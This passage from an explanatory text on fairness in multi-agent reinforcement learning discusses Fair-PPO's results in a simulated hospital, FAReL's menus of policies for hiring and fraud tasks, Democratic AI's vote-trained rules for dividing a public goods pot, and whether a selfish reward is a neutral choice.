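- Counterfactual fairness requires an agent's expected reward to stay the same if the attribute changes and nothing else does.
- Conditional statistical parity requires equal expected rewards among agents that share some legitimate reason for a difference, such as cars with the same top speed.

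La Malfa and colleagues measure violations of demographic parity by adding up the signed differences in reward between matched agents. If one human driver gets 5 less than a matching AI driver and another gets 5 more, the sum is zero even though neither pair is equal. Their group's later paper, *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (AAAI 2026), instead uses the absolute difference between the two groups' averages. This treats a gap in either direction as unfair, but gaps inside a group can still cancel out, as A's and B's do in the delivery example.

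Fair-PPO, the method in the AAAI paper, subtracts a penalty with two separately weighted parts during training. One part is the gap between the groups' average returns in the last episode. The other is the gap between the returns that the agents' estimators predict from the current state.

The researchers tested Fair-PPO in a berry-gathering world where half of the agents could move only every second turn. They compared it with FEN and SOTO, two earlier methods for training fair teams. FEN had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents but did much worse than the others on the Gini index and average reward. Its agents had learned to eat berries until none were left. A designer who looked only at the gap between groups would have chosen FEN.

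In the second test, three agents ran a simulated hospital with 300 new patients a day. They sent patients to wards, assigned escorts and moved doctors around. The protected attribute was a physical impairment that made some patients slow to move without help, so the fairness penalty here concerned patients, not the learning agents.

| Training method | Weights on past and predicted gaps | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between patient groups |
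|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0 and 0 | 106 | 6.8 |
| Fair-PPO | 0.25 and 0.25 | 106 | 7.0 |
| Fair-PPO | 0.25 and 0.5 | 106 | 6.6 |
| Fair-PPO | 0.5 and 0.25 | 69 | 5.3 |
| FEN | – | 223 | 11.8 |
| SOTO | – | 240 | 9.1 |

The method with the smallest gap in total rewards also treated the fewest patients. A gap can shrink because there is less reward to share, and relative to the number of patients treated, SOTO's gap is the smallest in the table. The effect of the penalty is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a system trained without a penalty treated only 64 patients a day instead of 106, so the drop to 69 may be due to differences between training runs. Under every method, about half or more of the patients went to the wrong ward, which suggests none of these systems had learned the task well.

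### A designer's sweep or a menu of trade-offs

The Fair-PPO researchers tried 25 combinations of two weights, setting each to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Such a sweep shows a designer what each setting leads to, which is more informative than guessing a weight in advance. But the designer then chooses a setting without asking the patients, who might well prefer the system that treats 240 of them with a gap of 9.1 to the one that treats 69 with a gap of 5.3.

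Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, argue that people can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness, but can choose more easily once they see the options. Their system therefore trains one network to produce many policies for the user to choose from. It leaves out any policy that another policy beats on one objective without doing worse on the rest. Before an episode, the user enters the performance and fairness scores they want, and the network selects actions aimed at reaching them.

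The system was tested on two simulated tasks, each with a single deciding agent. In one, the agent hired applicants for a team of 100, and in the other it chose which card payments to check for fraud. The fairness measures included equal opportunity, which requires qualified men and women to have the same chance of being hired, and individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment.

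In the hiring task, an agent trained only for performance scored almost perfectly on fairness between men and women, but less well on individual fairness. Cimpean and colleagues measured individual fairness by comparing the agent's probabilities of hiring across all pairs of applicants and, separately, by comparing each decision with the decisions for the five most similar applicants. Policies that scored well on one measure scored badly on the other. In the fraud task, changing just the formula for how similar two payments are changed how fair the same kind of policy appeared.

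A menu makes these conflicts visible, which is an advantage over a single weight. But the designer still makes much of the choice by deciding before training which fairness measures to include. The system also found so many policies that Cimpean and colleagues showed only a representative selection, and whoever makes that selection can influence the result. Somebody must also decide who chooses from the menu, because a hiring policy affects both the employer and a rejected applicant, who may want very different policies.

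### Redistribution rules trained on votes

Another approach is to let people vote on outcomes and train a system to win the vote. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used this approach to decide how to divide the pot in a public goods game for four people. As in the running example, each coin contributed added 1.6 to the pot. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

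Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and gives 5, while each of the others has 4 and gives all of them. The pot is then 27.2.

| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player's payoff | Each poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins given | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Paying players in proportion to the coins they give matches the Shapley credit in this game, because each coin adds the same amount whatever the others do. This rule removes the dilemma but preserves the richer player's advantage. Paying players by the fraction of their coins they give rewards the poorer players for giving all they have, but the richer player in this example would get 10 by giving nothing and only 8.8 by giving everything. In an experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under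 this second rule, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. When the payout was split equally, contributions declined over time.

Koster and colleagues then trained a network to design a more popular rule, in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played under various rules and trained simulated players to imitate them.
2. They trained the network to divide the pot in ways that would win the simulated players' votes.
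3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the network's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money.
4. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

The resulting rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against paying players by the number of coins they gave, and 55% against paying them by the fraction of their coins they gave. It was close to payment by fraction, but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. When inequality was greatest, it had no reliable advantage over payment by fraction.

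Of 736 people, 57% preferred the rule trained on human behaviour to one trained with simulated players who only maximised their own returns. When endowments were unequal, the rejected rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, so the rule lost the majority's votes even though it served their immediate interest. In another comparison, 61 former players practised dividing the pot and earned money for each vote they won, but 62% of the new players who tried both preferred the network's rule trained on human behaviour.

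The votes are good evidence of what people want after experiencing a rule, but they are not pure judgements of fairness. In pilot tests, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment, and the simulated voters followed that pattern. Three poorer players can also outvote one richer player, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority. The network had an incentive to consider the richer player because that player could stop contributing, so the method could be harder to apply where a minority's selfishness doesn't hurt the majority.

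Later work reduced the researchers' influence on the rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called HCMD-zero that starts from random rules and needs no rival rules designed by researchers. People vote between two runs of the current rule, simulated players learn from the votes, and the network learns a rule that should win more votes. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

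Researchers still choose whom to ask and how to combine their votes. Tacchetti and colleagues add that voters might act strategically if they know their behaviour will shape the rule, and that voting leaves out the discussion through which people sometimes change their minds. They also cite evidence that people may prefer equal splits even when contributions are unequal. Equal shares nonetheless did poorly in the 2022 votes, possibly because those voters had lived with the consequences of the rule, including falling contributions. People asked to divide a fixed sum might answer differently.

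### Which agents people want as partners

People can also judge an agent by playing with it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), participants played a two-player dilemma with agents trained towards different social value orientations. They rated how warm (well-intentioned) and how competent the agents seemed. These impressions helped to predict which agents participants preferred, even after accounting for the scores. They were also a better predictor than the scores of whether a participant would choose to play with the same agent again or play alone.

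A designer who tunes an agent only for a high joint score could therefore produce a partner that people avoid. But people's ratings of an agent they work with can't replace a measure of how the whole group fares, because the agent may seem warm to the person it is helping while it takes apples from a third party.

### Whether a selfish reward is neutral

Every method of collecting people's views ends with a number for training to maximise, and one objection to all of them is that this number obscures a moral choice. Nobody can tell from a weight of 0.5 on a gap between patients how many patients go untreated. A client who sees only "α = 1" for α-fairness in a settings file can't tell how much more a poorer agent's gain counts than a richer one's, let alone object to it.

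The usual reply is that choosing a selfish reward is also a moral choice, because it gives the group's results a weight of zero. In the public goods game, this means ignoring what a contributed token brings to the other three agents. Koster and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to show players what happens without a referee. They chose equal division of the pot as the default and called this an assumption.

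The reply is right that no setting is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular weight above zero. A designer who uses selfish rewards can still promote fairness by combining them with contracts or with a redistribution rule that people have voted for. And when agents have different owners, a designer who sets a common weight decides for everyone, not just for one agent as an owner does by leaving its reward selfish.

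The designer can partly answer the objection by describing a weight through its results. For the work slots, the designer can explain to a client that α = 1 means A would give up 15 so that B gains 5, and show the corresponding figures for other settings, instead of asking the client to approve the number alone.
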